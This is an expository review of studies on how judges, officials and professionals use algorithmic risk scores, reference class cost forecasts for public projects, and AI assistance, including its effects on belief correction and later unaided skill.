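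Most studies can't separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation, because courts introduce both at once. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, was better able to separate them because Kentucky's judges already had access to the predictions before a law added recommendations.

Before and after the law, a court officer filled in the same checklist for each defendant. It covered the defendant's criminal record, the charge and a few personal facts, such as whether the defendant had a verified address. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer described the case to a judge by phone. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within minutes.

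From June 8, 2011, the law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of defendants fell below the cut-off of 14 points, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature could have used the same predictions with a cut-off of 4, which would have matched the judges' existing practice.

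In about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. Albright then looked at the cut-offs between risk levels, where defendants with 13 and 14 points, for example, have almost the same risk. The table shows how much more often judges gave lenient bail to defendants just below each cut-off than to those just above it.

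| Boundary | What differs across it | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 or 14 points) | The risk label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 or 6 points) | Only the risk label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so the 6.2-percentage-point change in the first row is an increase of about 40%. Part of this increase could be because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which some officers and judges had previously skipped. The second row helps to measure this effect, because both groups at that boundary got the same recommendation. Before the law, the gap between them was already about four-fifths of its later size, which suggests that judges had been using the risk levels in about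 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised the rate of lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

She also looked at people accused of a misdemeanor who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about them from the label "low risk," but the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed who gets blamed for a mistake. Everyone can see a judge's mistake when she releases a man who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a man she jailed was harmless, which is the same selective labels problem that researchers face. A judge who worries about her reputation therefore has a reason to jail too many people. Once the law recommends release, she can defend a release that goes wrong by saying that she followed the recommendation.

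In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when the chance of misconduct, multiplied by the blame she would get for it, exceeds the burden to her of jailing someone. Suppose the burden is 1 and the blame is 4. For a defendant with a 30% risk, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so she sets money bail. If the recommendation halves the blame, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so she releases him even though her estimate of his risk is still 30%.

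Some anecdotal evidence supports this. After New York City's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required them to. A high-risk rating can also make release harder to justify. A school therapist asked how anyone could let a person go after a tool had rated that person high risk.

The Kentucky data fit Albright's explanation but don't rule out others. Judges may have deferred to the legislature about how much risk was acceptable. Or they may have concluded from the recommendation that "moderate" risk was lower than they had assumed, although this doesn't easily explain the change for people with no risk factors. Unless this last explanation is right, the law changed decisions without improving anyone's estimates. Whether the decisions improved depends on whether the legislature's tolerance for risk was more reasonable than the judges'.

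The doctors in Lee's chest pain trial may also have ignored the triage recommendations partly because they feared blame. The recommendations came on a sticker from a research team, which would protect a doctor from blame much less than a state law protects a judge.

### Do judges improve on the algorithm?

A judge who overrides a risk score may have decisive information that the score lacks, or may be making a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to use a pretrial risk score. Judges there saw the score and a recommendation, and often overrode them.

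Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because she wanted to release more people would therefore do as well as the algorithm, and she would do worse only if she chose the wrong people to release. They used the differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

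On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the judges, 10% did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The two groups of judges used the recorded facts similarly and overrode the algorithm about equally often for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, and the weaker judges to demographic factors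 such as race. The study included only 62 judges, so these contrasts are suggestive. The groups did not differ in experience, but the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The Public Safety Assessment scores defendants using their age and roughly eight facts about their charge and record. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge received this information in a random half of cases.

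Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They could measure whether the advice changed the number of people needlessly required to post cash bail, but not the number itself. Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without advice, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. If the judge releases 20 more of these people without cash bail in one group, she must have needlessly required it from 20 fewer.

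The advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate, and it changed few decisions. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in nearly 70% of cases when the judge did not see them. Seeing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the roughly 950 cases with advice. Even if most of those changes had been improvements, a trial of this size could have missed the benefit.

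Compared with the judge, the algorithm alone would have demanded cash bail from many more people who would have committed no crime. The data favor the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

Most judges in one city did worse than their algorithm, but the judge in Dane County did better than the one used there. Much of this difference could come from how the two studies compare judges with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the algorithm's recommendations as they are, so a harsh cut-off counts against it.

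The same judge and algorithm can produce both results. For example, suppose 25 of 100 defendants would reoffend if released, and everyone who isn't released stays in jail.

| Who decides | Released | Reoffend after release | Jailed needlessly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 70 | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| Algorithm with its own cut-off | 50 | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 70 | 12 | 17 | 29 |

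The judge does better under Ben-Michael's method, with 33 errors to the algorithm's 39, but the algorithm does better under Angelova's, because fewer of the 70 people it releases reoffend. This algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its cut-off is too low. A court could fix that by changing the cut-off, without replacing the algorithm or the judge.

The two places also used different tools, which may explain some of the difference, and the people deciding in Dane County may have been more like Angelova's best judges than her typical ones. The Dane County results are interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases. In both places, though, judges with a score did not do detectably better, on average, than the judge alone or the algorithm alone, whichever was better. This is consistent with what Vaccaro and colleagues found across their experiments.

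### Ignored tools, wrong scores and hiring tests

Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new risk-scoring tool for sentencing. They called it useless, boring and a waste of time. A tool that judges ignore can't help or harm their judgment, however accurate it is. Pruss thinks judges ignored the tool because counties differed in whether they prepared the reports that would normally carry such information, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and the results did not reach judges in a useful form. She doesn't think distrust of algorithms explains it.

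In a 2017 evaluation, the criminologist Richard Berk found that when Pennsylvania's parole board used machine learning forecasts, it released about as many prisoners as before but chose them differently, and rearrests seemed to fall. This is one of the few field studies in which a risk score appears to have improved outcomes. Risk scores may be well suited to parole because the risk of release is central to the board's decision, whereas a sentencing judge must also consider what the crime deserves.

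Overriding is common elsewhere. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations up to 66% of the time. The pretrial officers who administer the tools also override them. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, observed these officers and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organizational pressures. The advice a judge sees may therefore already include an officer's judgment.

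Overriding helps when the score is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-abuse hotline workers use a score for the risk to the child to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct ones.

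The workers were not simply ignoring the tool, because their decisions had changed after it arrived. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had other information, including the call itself. This is the best field evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but it only concerns scores that didn't fit the facts of the case. A worker would find it much harder to notice a score computed correctly from misleading records.

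People don't always catch such errors. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guideline worksheets. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too long or too short, the actual sentence tended to shift in the same direction. People may have missed these errors because there is no obviously right sentence length to check the recommendation against.

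In hiring, overrides mostly made outcomes worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still choose applicants with worse test results over those with better ones. Managers who did so more often, when choosing from similar applicants, ended up with employees who left sooner.

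If managers had been using private information well, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. But the selective labels problem applies here too, because a company never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Managers also care about more than length of employment, and may reasonably accept a higher chance that a very good worker will leave.

### Effects on racial disparity

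None of the common tools uses race, but many of the facts they use are related to it. In Virginia, white defendants were 26% more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence. Prior incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the difference in scores.

A score whose labels are equally accurate for two groups can still burden one of them more. Suppose that in both groups 60% of people labeled high risk reoffend, as do 10% of those labeled low risk. In the first group 40 of 100 people reoffend, so the tool must label 60 high risk. In the second group 20 of 100 reoffend, and the tool labels 20 high risk. The tool therefore gives a high-risk label to 24 of the 60 people who would not reoffend in the first group (40%), but to only 8 of 80 in the second (10%). When base rates differ, no realistic tool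 can both give its labels the same meaning in each group and wrongly label the same share of non-reoffenders high risk. Recorded base rates may also differ partly because the police arrest people in some neighborhoods more readily.

When one group has a higher average score, using the scores doesn't necessarily make decisions more unequal, since judges already treated the groups differently without them. In Kleinberg's simulation, the algorithm reduced both crime and racial disparities in jailing. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparity statewide, though they could not rule out a 12% relative increase in sentence length for Black defendants. In the courts that responded most to the score, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their sentences became about 17% longer.

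Judges' discretion contributed to this. When defendants were not recommended for an alternative punishment, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give one to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. Stevenson and Doleac also cite two earlier bail studies, one by Stevenson and one by Albright, which found that racial disparities widened after courts adopted risk scores, largely because some regions used the scores more than others.

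In Dane County, the advice did not significantly change errors for white or non-white defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 21 articles that also found little evidence of a disparate effect by race, but few of the studies were high quality. The effect seems to depend less on the score than on which judges use it and which defendants they make exceptions for.

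## Reference class forecasts in public projects and evidence given to policymakers

Some governments give their planners less freedom to ignore the outside view than judges have to ignore a risk score. Before approving a railway or a road, these governments add a percentage to its estimated cost, based on how far similar projects went over budget. This is reference class forecasting, which the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed from Kahneman and Tversky's remedy for the planning fallacy.

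*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that, after inflation, rail projects cost an average of 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

### Calculating the uplift

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a class of similar projects that are already complete.
2. Calculate how far each one went over its estimate, and rank them from the smallest overrun to the largest.
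3. Decide how much risk of going over budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that the matching share of past projects stayed within, and add that percentage, called the uplift, to the new estimate.

budget = estimated cost × (1 + uplift)

If the government accepts a 20% risk of an overrun, for example, the uplift is the percentage overrun that 80% of past projects did not exceed. Only this percentage comes from the outside view, and it is applied to the planners' own estimate.

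The British transport department's current evidence comes from *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), which draws on 355 rail projects. Suppose planners estimate that a new railway will cost £200 million, and the government is about to make its final decision on whether to build it.

| Basis for the budget | Uplift | Budget |
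|---|---|---|
| 50% risk of overrun | 19% | £238 million |
| Average overrun | 30% | £260 million |
| 20% risk of overrun | 60% | £320 million |

The average is well above the 50% figure because a few projects go very far over budget. IT projects are more extreme. Half of them cost no more than estimated, but the average overrun was 42%, so a budget with a 50% risk of overrun would include no uplift.

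Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level for a funder with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But because overruns are so lopsided here, a funder that built many such railways would budget £238 million for each and spend £260 million on average. It should budget for the average cost instead.

The uplift can also change whether a project looks worth building. If the railway's benefits are worth £300 million, they are 1.5 times the estimated cost, but only 1.15 times the cost after the average uplift. Past rail projects also attracted about 25% fewer passengers than forecast. If benefits shrink in proportion, they fall to 0.87 times the uplifted cost, so the railway costs more than it is worth.

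These numbers depend heavily on the reference class. The first British table, from 2004, used 46 rail projects and gave uplifts of 40% and 57%, compared with 19% and 60% in the newer table. Under the 2004 table, the railway's budget at a 50% risk would have been £280 million instead of £238 million. Only 18 of the 355 rail projects in the newer class were British.

The uplifts for earlier planning stages seem less well supported. For rail, the uplift at a 20% risk rises from 60% at the final decision to 77% one stage earlier and 121% at the stage before that. The uplifts for roads, for bridges and tunnels, and for buildings are also 17 and 61 percentage points higher at those stages than at the final decision, so the increases probably reflect one general adjustment rather than separate records for each kind of project.

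### How governments use it

Britain was the first country to make the method compulsory. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending, requires explicit adjustments for optimism, based where possible on an organization's own past errors. The Department for Transport also asks planners to list what could go wrong and estimate the cost of each risk, which is an inside view. Its *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) warns that the biases behind low estimates can affect this list too, so the list does not replace the uplift for optimism.

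The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants working for the Scottish Parliament applied the new uplifts and got £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. They said even these figures were probably too low because the plans were still at an early stage. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. It combined parts of two planned lines, so it is not a clean test of either forecast, but the promoters' figure was clearly too optimistic.

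Denmark made the method compulsory soon after Britain did, according to *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025). In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and others compared 25 roadwork projects with 863 similar ones to check how accurate the forecasts had been. Several other governments have used the method on individual projects.

A larger budget may tempt contractors and managers to spend it. Flyvbjerg acknowledged this risk and recommended tight contracts. HM Treasury now tells departments that they should not normally give projects the extra money and should instead use the figure to plan central reserves.

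### Whether overruns fell

The main evaluation is Park (2021), *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. An earlier study for the Treasury had found an average overrun of 38% across 50 large public projects. Park examined 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%.

Much of this fall may have causes other than better forecasting. The earlier study covered public projects of many kinds, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. The two studies also measured overruns from different stages. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which is based on the earlier study, ties its higher uplifts to the outline business case, when much of the design is still open. Park counted only increases after a project was fully designed. Park also left out projects that were canceled or still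 unfinished in 2019, and these may include some of the worst.

Park's measure is also a problem because it compares final costs with budgets that already included the allowance for risk. If planners estimate £100 million for a road that ends up costing £140 million, the overrun is 40%. If a rule raises the budget to £140 million, the overrun is zero, although the road costs the same and the planners' estimate is no better. The larger budget helps a treasury that needs to know how much to set aside, but the smaller overrun does not show that projects became cheaper or that governments chose better ones.

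Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had simulated many combinations of risks instead of using a reference class. The American budgets were meant to be sufficient for 70% of projects but were sufficient for only 53%. The British budgets were meant to be sufficient for 50% and were sufficient for 62%. With 39 British projects, a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten if the true rate were 50%. The American shortfall is harder to attribute to chance, but the two countries differ in many ways besides their forecasting methods.

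*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) studies a single Danish case and reaches the opposite conclusion. In 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace the country's railway signals, with a budget based on reference class forecasting. The project seemed to go to plan until late 2015. Over the next two years its managers announced that they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than they had promised.

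One failure can't show that the method is inaccurate in general, because a budget with a 20% risk of overrun should be exceeded one time in five. Using up a reserve is not a forecasting error either, since that is what a reserve is for. The delay and the reduced plans are more damaging. They also show why cost overruns alone are a poor measure of success, since a project can stay within budget by delivering less.

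Most of the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favor reference class forecasting, usually because it would have predicted the costs of past projects better than the original estimates did. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, it did best before the design was complete, while statistical models based on detailed estimates did better afterwards. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no pressing need for it because the existing forecasts were fairly accurate.

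Better cost forecasts do not necessarily lead to better project choices. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, using reference class forecasts would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that were worth building. The projects' overall economic performance would not have improved.

A uniform uplift can easily lead a government to reject worthwhile projects and approve wasteful ones. Suppose planners estimate £100 million for each of two dams, and the government adds 50%, so each forecast is £150 million. The first dam would actually cost £105 million and bring benefits of £130 million, but the government rejects it because the forecast exceeds the benefits. The second would cost £190 million and bring benefits of £160 million, but the government approves it because the forecast is below the benefits. Both decisions are wrong even though the average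 forecast is close to the average actual cost of £147.5 million.

A panel that reviewed the British transport department's methods makes a similar criticism in *Transport Appraisal Review*. It considers uplifts "of little value" unless they vary accurately with each project's details, such as its geology or the permissions it needs. Varying uplifts this way would improve them if those details predict overruns, but it is not obvious that they do. Oxford Global Projects tested whether transport overruns varied with a project's region, planned length or budget. Region and budget made no significant difference overall, and planned length made none once the researchers allowed for the type of project. They had no data on geology or permissions, so the panel could still be right about those.

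### Optimism, deception or selection

Flyvbjerg argues that bad data and crude models can't explain the overruns, because honest technical errors should average out to about zero and shrink as methods improve. He offers two other explanations, optimism (the planning fallacy) and strategic underestimation, in which promoters deliberately understate the cost to win approval. Cities compete for the same national funds, so a city that gave honest figures while the others did not would lose funding.

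Selection is a third possible cause of cost overruns, and it requires neither optimism nor dishonesty. Suppose two proposed roads would each cost £100 million, and their planners make honest, independent estimates that are equally likely to be £80 million or £120 million. A government that builds the road with the lower estimate will pick one at £80 million three times out of four. The estimate it picks will average £90 million, which is £10 million too low, even though the planners' errors average zero across all proposals.

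Overruns on finished projects can't by themselves distinguish between these explanations. Flyvbjerg has interviews in which project managers confirm the pressure to give low figures, and these are better evidence of deception than the overruns. Other researchers blame ordinary error and the complexity of large projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one study that found no sign of optimism and then assumed that strategic underestimation was the cause.

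An uplift corrects the average overrun, whatever its cause, as long as people don't change their behavior in response. Honest optimists have no reason to change, but strategic promoters do. Suppose a promoter knows that a railway will cost £150 million but submits an estimate of £100 million. A 60% uplift raises the budget to £160 million, which is enough. If the promoter expects the uplift and submits £80 million instead, the budget is only £128 million.

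Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about how serious this problem is. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that the method should reduce every kind of bias if independent agencies carry out the check. Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where deception was the main problem, unless governments also punished misleading forecasts. Park takes the fall in British overruns as support for Kahneman, but the comparison is too weak to settle the question.

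### Correcting a budget without changing minds

An uplift has an advantage over most of the aids in the experiments and trials because it changes the budget even if nobody believes it. The planner of the £200 million railway may remain certain of that figure, but the budget will still be £320 million. Kahneman's textbook team heard an outside view and ignored it, but an uplift rule would have changed their official schedule even if their expectations stayed the same. Kentucky's automatic release program likewise had a much larger effect than advice to judges.

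Such a rule can therefore correct an institution's forecast without debiasing any of the people in it. It also spares them the difficulty of combining two opinions, because the formula does that for them. But it can't make a minister act on the corrected figure. If the minister wants the railway for political reasons, the uplift only gives a clearer idea of what it will cost.

People also keep considerable influence over the result, because someone has to choose the reference class, produce the first estimate and decide how much risk is acceptable. The more persuasive part of Themsen's argument is that people's interests and assumptions enter every cost estimate and that no technique can remove them.

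Planners who believe their project is different can also bring back the inside view by reducing the uplift. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller uplift only when managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on past projects. The Treasury lets planners reduce the uplift in proportion to the risks they have prevented. This is reasonable in principle, since a project that has already surveyed the ground should face fewer surprises. But Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody has a statistical basis for saying how much a given precaution should reduce the uplift.

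### Software that finds comparable projects

Researchers have begun to use machine learning to make reference classes more specific. One system for IT projects finds the past projects most similar to a new one and builds a distribution from their overruns. Another groups past projects by several features at once. In a study of large offshore oil and gas projects, machine learning models trained on reference class data predicted costs and delays considerably better than the reference class alone.

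These tools could answer the British panel's complaint that uplifts ignore the details of each project. But they need many comparable records, which are hard to find for rare projects such as nuclear plants, and private companies may not want to share theirs. The studies that Cantarelli and colleagues describe test how accurate the forecasts are, but not whether officials who receive them approve better projects. A complicated model may also be easier to dispute than a simple table, which would weaken the main advantage of a fixed rule.

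### When officials can ignore the evidence

Most evidence reaches officials as advice, so its effect depends on how they respond to it. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated the effect of a development program, saw evaluation results and revised their estimates.

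Policymakers changed their estimates more when results were better than they expected than when results were worse, which Vivalt and Coville call asymmetric optimism. Suppose an official expects a program to raise school enrollment by 5 percentage points. If she moves her estimate 60% of the way toward a better result but only 30% of the way toward a worse one, a result of 9 points raises it to 7.4, while a result of 1 point lowers it to 3.8. An official who sees equal amounts of good and bad news will gradually become too hopeful. This matters for reference class forecasts because they are nearly always bad news for a project's supporters.

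Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. An estimate of 5 points with a plausible range of 4 to 6 should move an official much more than the same estimate with a range of −5 to 15. An official who treats them alike will give too much weight to small studies and to small reference classes, such as one with ten projects.

*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and they revised their beliefs after learning them. They also valued studies with larger samples more highly, a more sensible response than Vivalt and Coville found. The two results seem to conflict, but a sample size may be easier to understand than a range of uncertainty.

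In the second experiment, some mayors learned about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that their municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points. It is one of the clearest cases of statistical evidence changing a government's actions and not just its officials' opinions.

But the letters were an easy case because they are cheap and simple, they bring in money, and hardly anyone has a reason to oppose them. Mayors learned from the research about something new they could do, whereas a reference class forecast predicts that a project they already want will cost more than planned. The experiment is good evidence that officials use helpful information when they get it, but weaker evidence that they would give up a favorite project.

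Officials may also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group of people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about fictional schoolteachers using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information suggested that the prediction might be wrong.

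In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. People followed matching advice more often, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, so replacing the expert with an algorithm would not have removed the problem.

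A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, but it did not find the stereotype effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when handling childcare benefits, and many families had suffered. This is plausible, but there was no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal, so civil servants may have been less prone to the effect all along.

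## Studies of repeated use and of what remains when the aid is removed

A person may respond differently to an aid after using it a hundred times, whereas an uplift rule adds the same percentage to every budget. A doctor may learn which of a tool's predictions to trust, or she may stop reading them. She may also get better or worse at judging patients on her own, which matters when the tool is unavailable.

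### Four effects of repeated use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that distinguish these changes. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients in her sixth month at a clinic. The number she gets right depends on her history with an AI tool.

| Her history with the tool | Correct diagnoses in month six |
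|---|---|
| She has never had it | 70 |
| She gets it for the first time in month six | 80 |
| She has had it since month one and still has it | 76 |
| She had it for five months and has just lost it | 66 |

- The global effect compares having the tool all along with never having it: 76 − 70 = 6 more correct diagnoses.
- The immediate effect compares using it for the first time with never having it: 80 − 70 = 10 more.
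- The habituation effect compares long use with first use: 76 − 80 = 4 fewer.
- The skilling effect compares losing the tool after long use with never having had it: 66 − 70 = 4 fewer. A negative skilling effect is deskilling, and a positive one is upskilling.

The global effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, here 10 − 4 = 6. A short experiment measures roughly the immediate effect, but a hospital that plans to keep the tool needs to know the global effect. The skilling effect corresponds to the third test of debiasing, whether people's judgment improves when they work without the aid.

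A negative habituation effect has at least two possible causes. The doctor may have come to accept whatever the tool suggests, or she may have begun to ignore it, as many Virginia judges did with their risk scores. The measured effect is the same in both cases, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users as well. If performance instead fell at first and then improved, that would suggest that people need time to learn the tool and should practice before using it on real patients.

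Researchers have mostly not measured these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use. Many trials randomize each case, so the same doctor has the tool for some patients and not for others. Her unassisted cases then no longer show how she would do if she had never seen the tool. Suppose that having it for half her patients lowers her unassisted score from 70 to 67, and that she scores 78 with it. If she had it for every patient, she would be more used to it and would score 76. The trial would report a gain of 11 points, although adopting the tool for every patient would bring a gain of only 6.

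The bail trial in Dane County randomized cases this way. Its researchers looked for carry-over from one case to the next and found none, but they acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four effects. Some doctors always have the tool, some never do, and others either gain it or lose it at staggered dates. The design requires more doctors than an ordinary trial to estimate the global effect equally well, which may be one reason such trials are rare.

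### Corrected beliefs

A person can keep a corrected belief about one case without getting better at judging other cases. The best evidence that an AI can correct a belief for months comes from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, while a control group talked with the model about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

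It is less clear whether seeing a bare probability has any lasting effect. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, some radiologists assessed the same patients both with and without the AI's prediction, with a gap of at least two weeks to keep memories of the first reading from affecting the second. In case the gap was too short, the researchers also ran a version in which radiologists saw the AI's prediction for a patient only after assessing that patient without it. They found no sign that the order of the readings affected accuracy, although radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. This is only weak evidence that the predictions had no lasting effect, because seeing them had not changed average accuracy in the first place.

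A radiologist has little reason to remember a number about one patient's lungs, whereas someone who holds a conspiracy theory may think about it often and recall the arguments against it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up to the study of conversations about conspiracy theories, in which the effect disappeared when the model tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

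Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to judge new claims. They adapted Costello's method for news items, each a headline with a picture. Over four weeks, 67 people completed three sessions. In each session, participants judged four items as real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items without the AI.

The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items discussed. But accuracy on new items, tested right after the conversations, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The whole decline came from fake items that people took for real.

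This drop is poor evidence that the AI damaged anyone's judgment. No comparison group did the same task for a month without AI, and participants may have been tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the AI that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the fall could be chance, though a large improvement is unlikely. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people of the right answer, and a chatbot designed to teach might have done better.

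### Skills after AI help

Randomized experiments with a control group give stronger evidence about skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on fraction problems. For the first twelve problems, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could simply ask it for the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve alone. The other experiments followed the same plan, and the table shows how people did on the final three problems.

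| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, they had excluded 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 41 of 163 from the other group, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given beforehand. The gap shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

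People who copied answers also got less practice than the control group, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Motivation may explain some of it too. Pay did not depend on correct answers and skipping carried no penalty, so people who had just lost an easy source of answers had little reason to try hard. The final problems came within minutes of the AI's removal, so nobody knows whether the groups would still have differed the next day.

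The way people used the AI seemed to affect their later performance. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this result doesn't establish that hints are harmless. The remaining 12% said they had not used it at all, and they solved 89% of the problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Leaving the AI unused could not have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but it consisted of only three easy problems.

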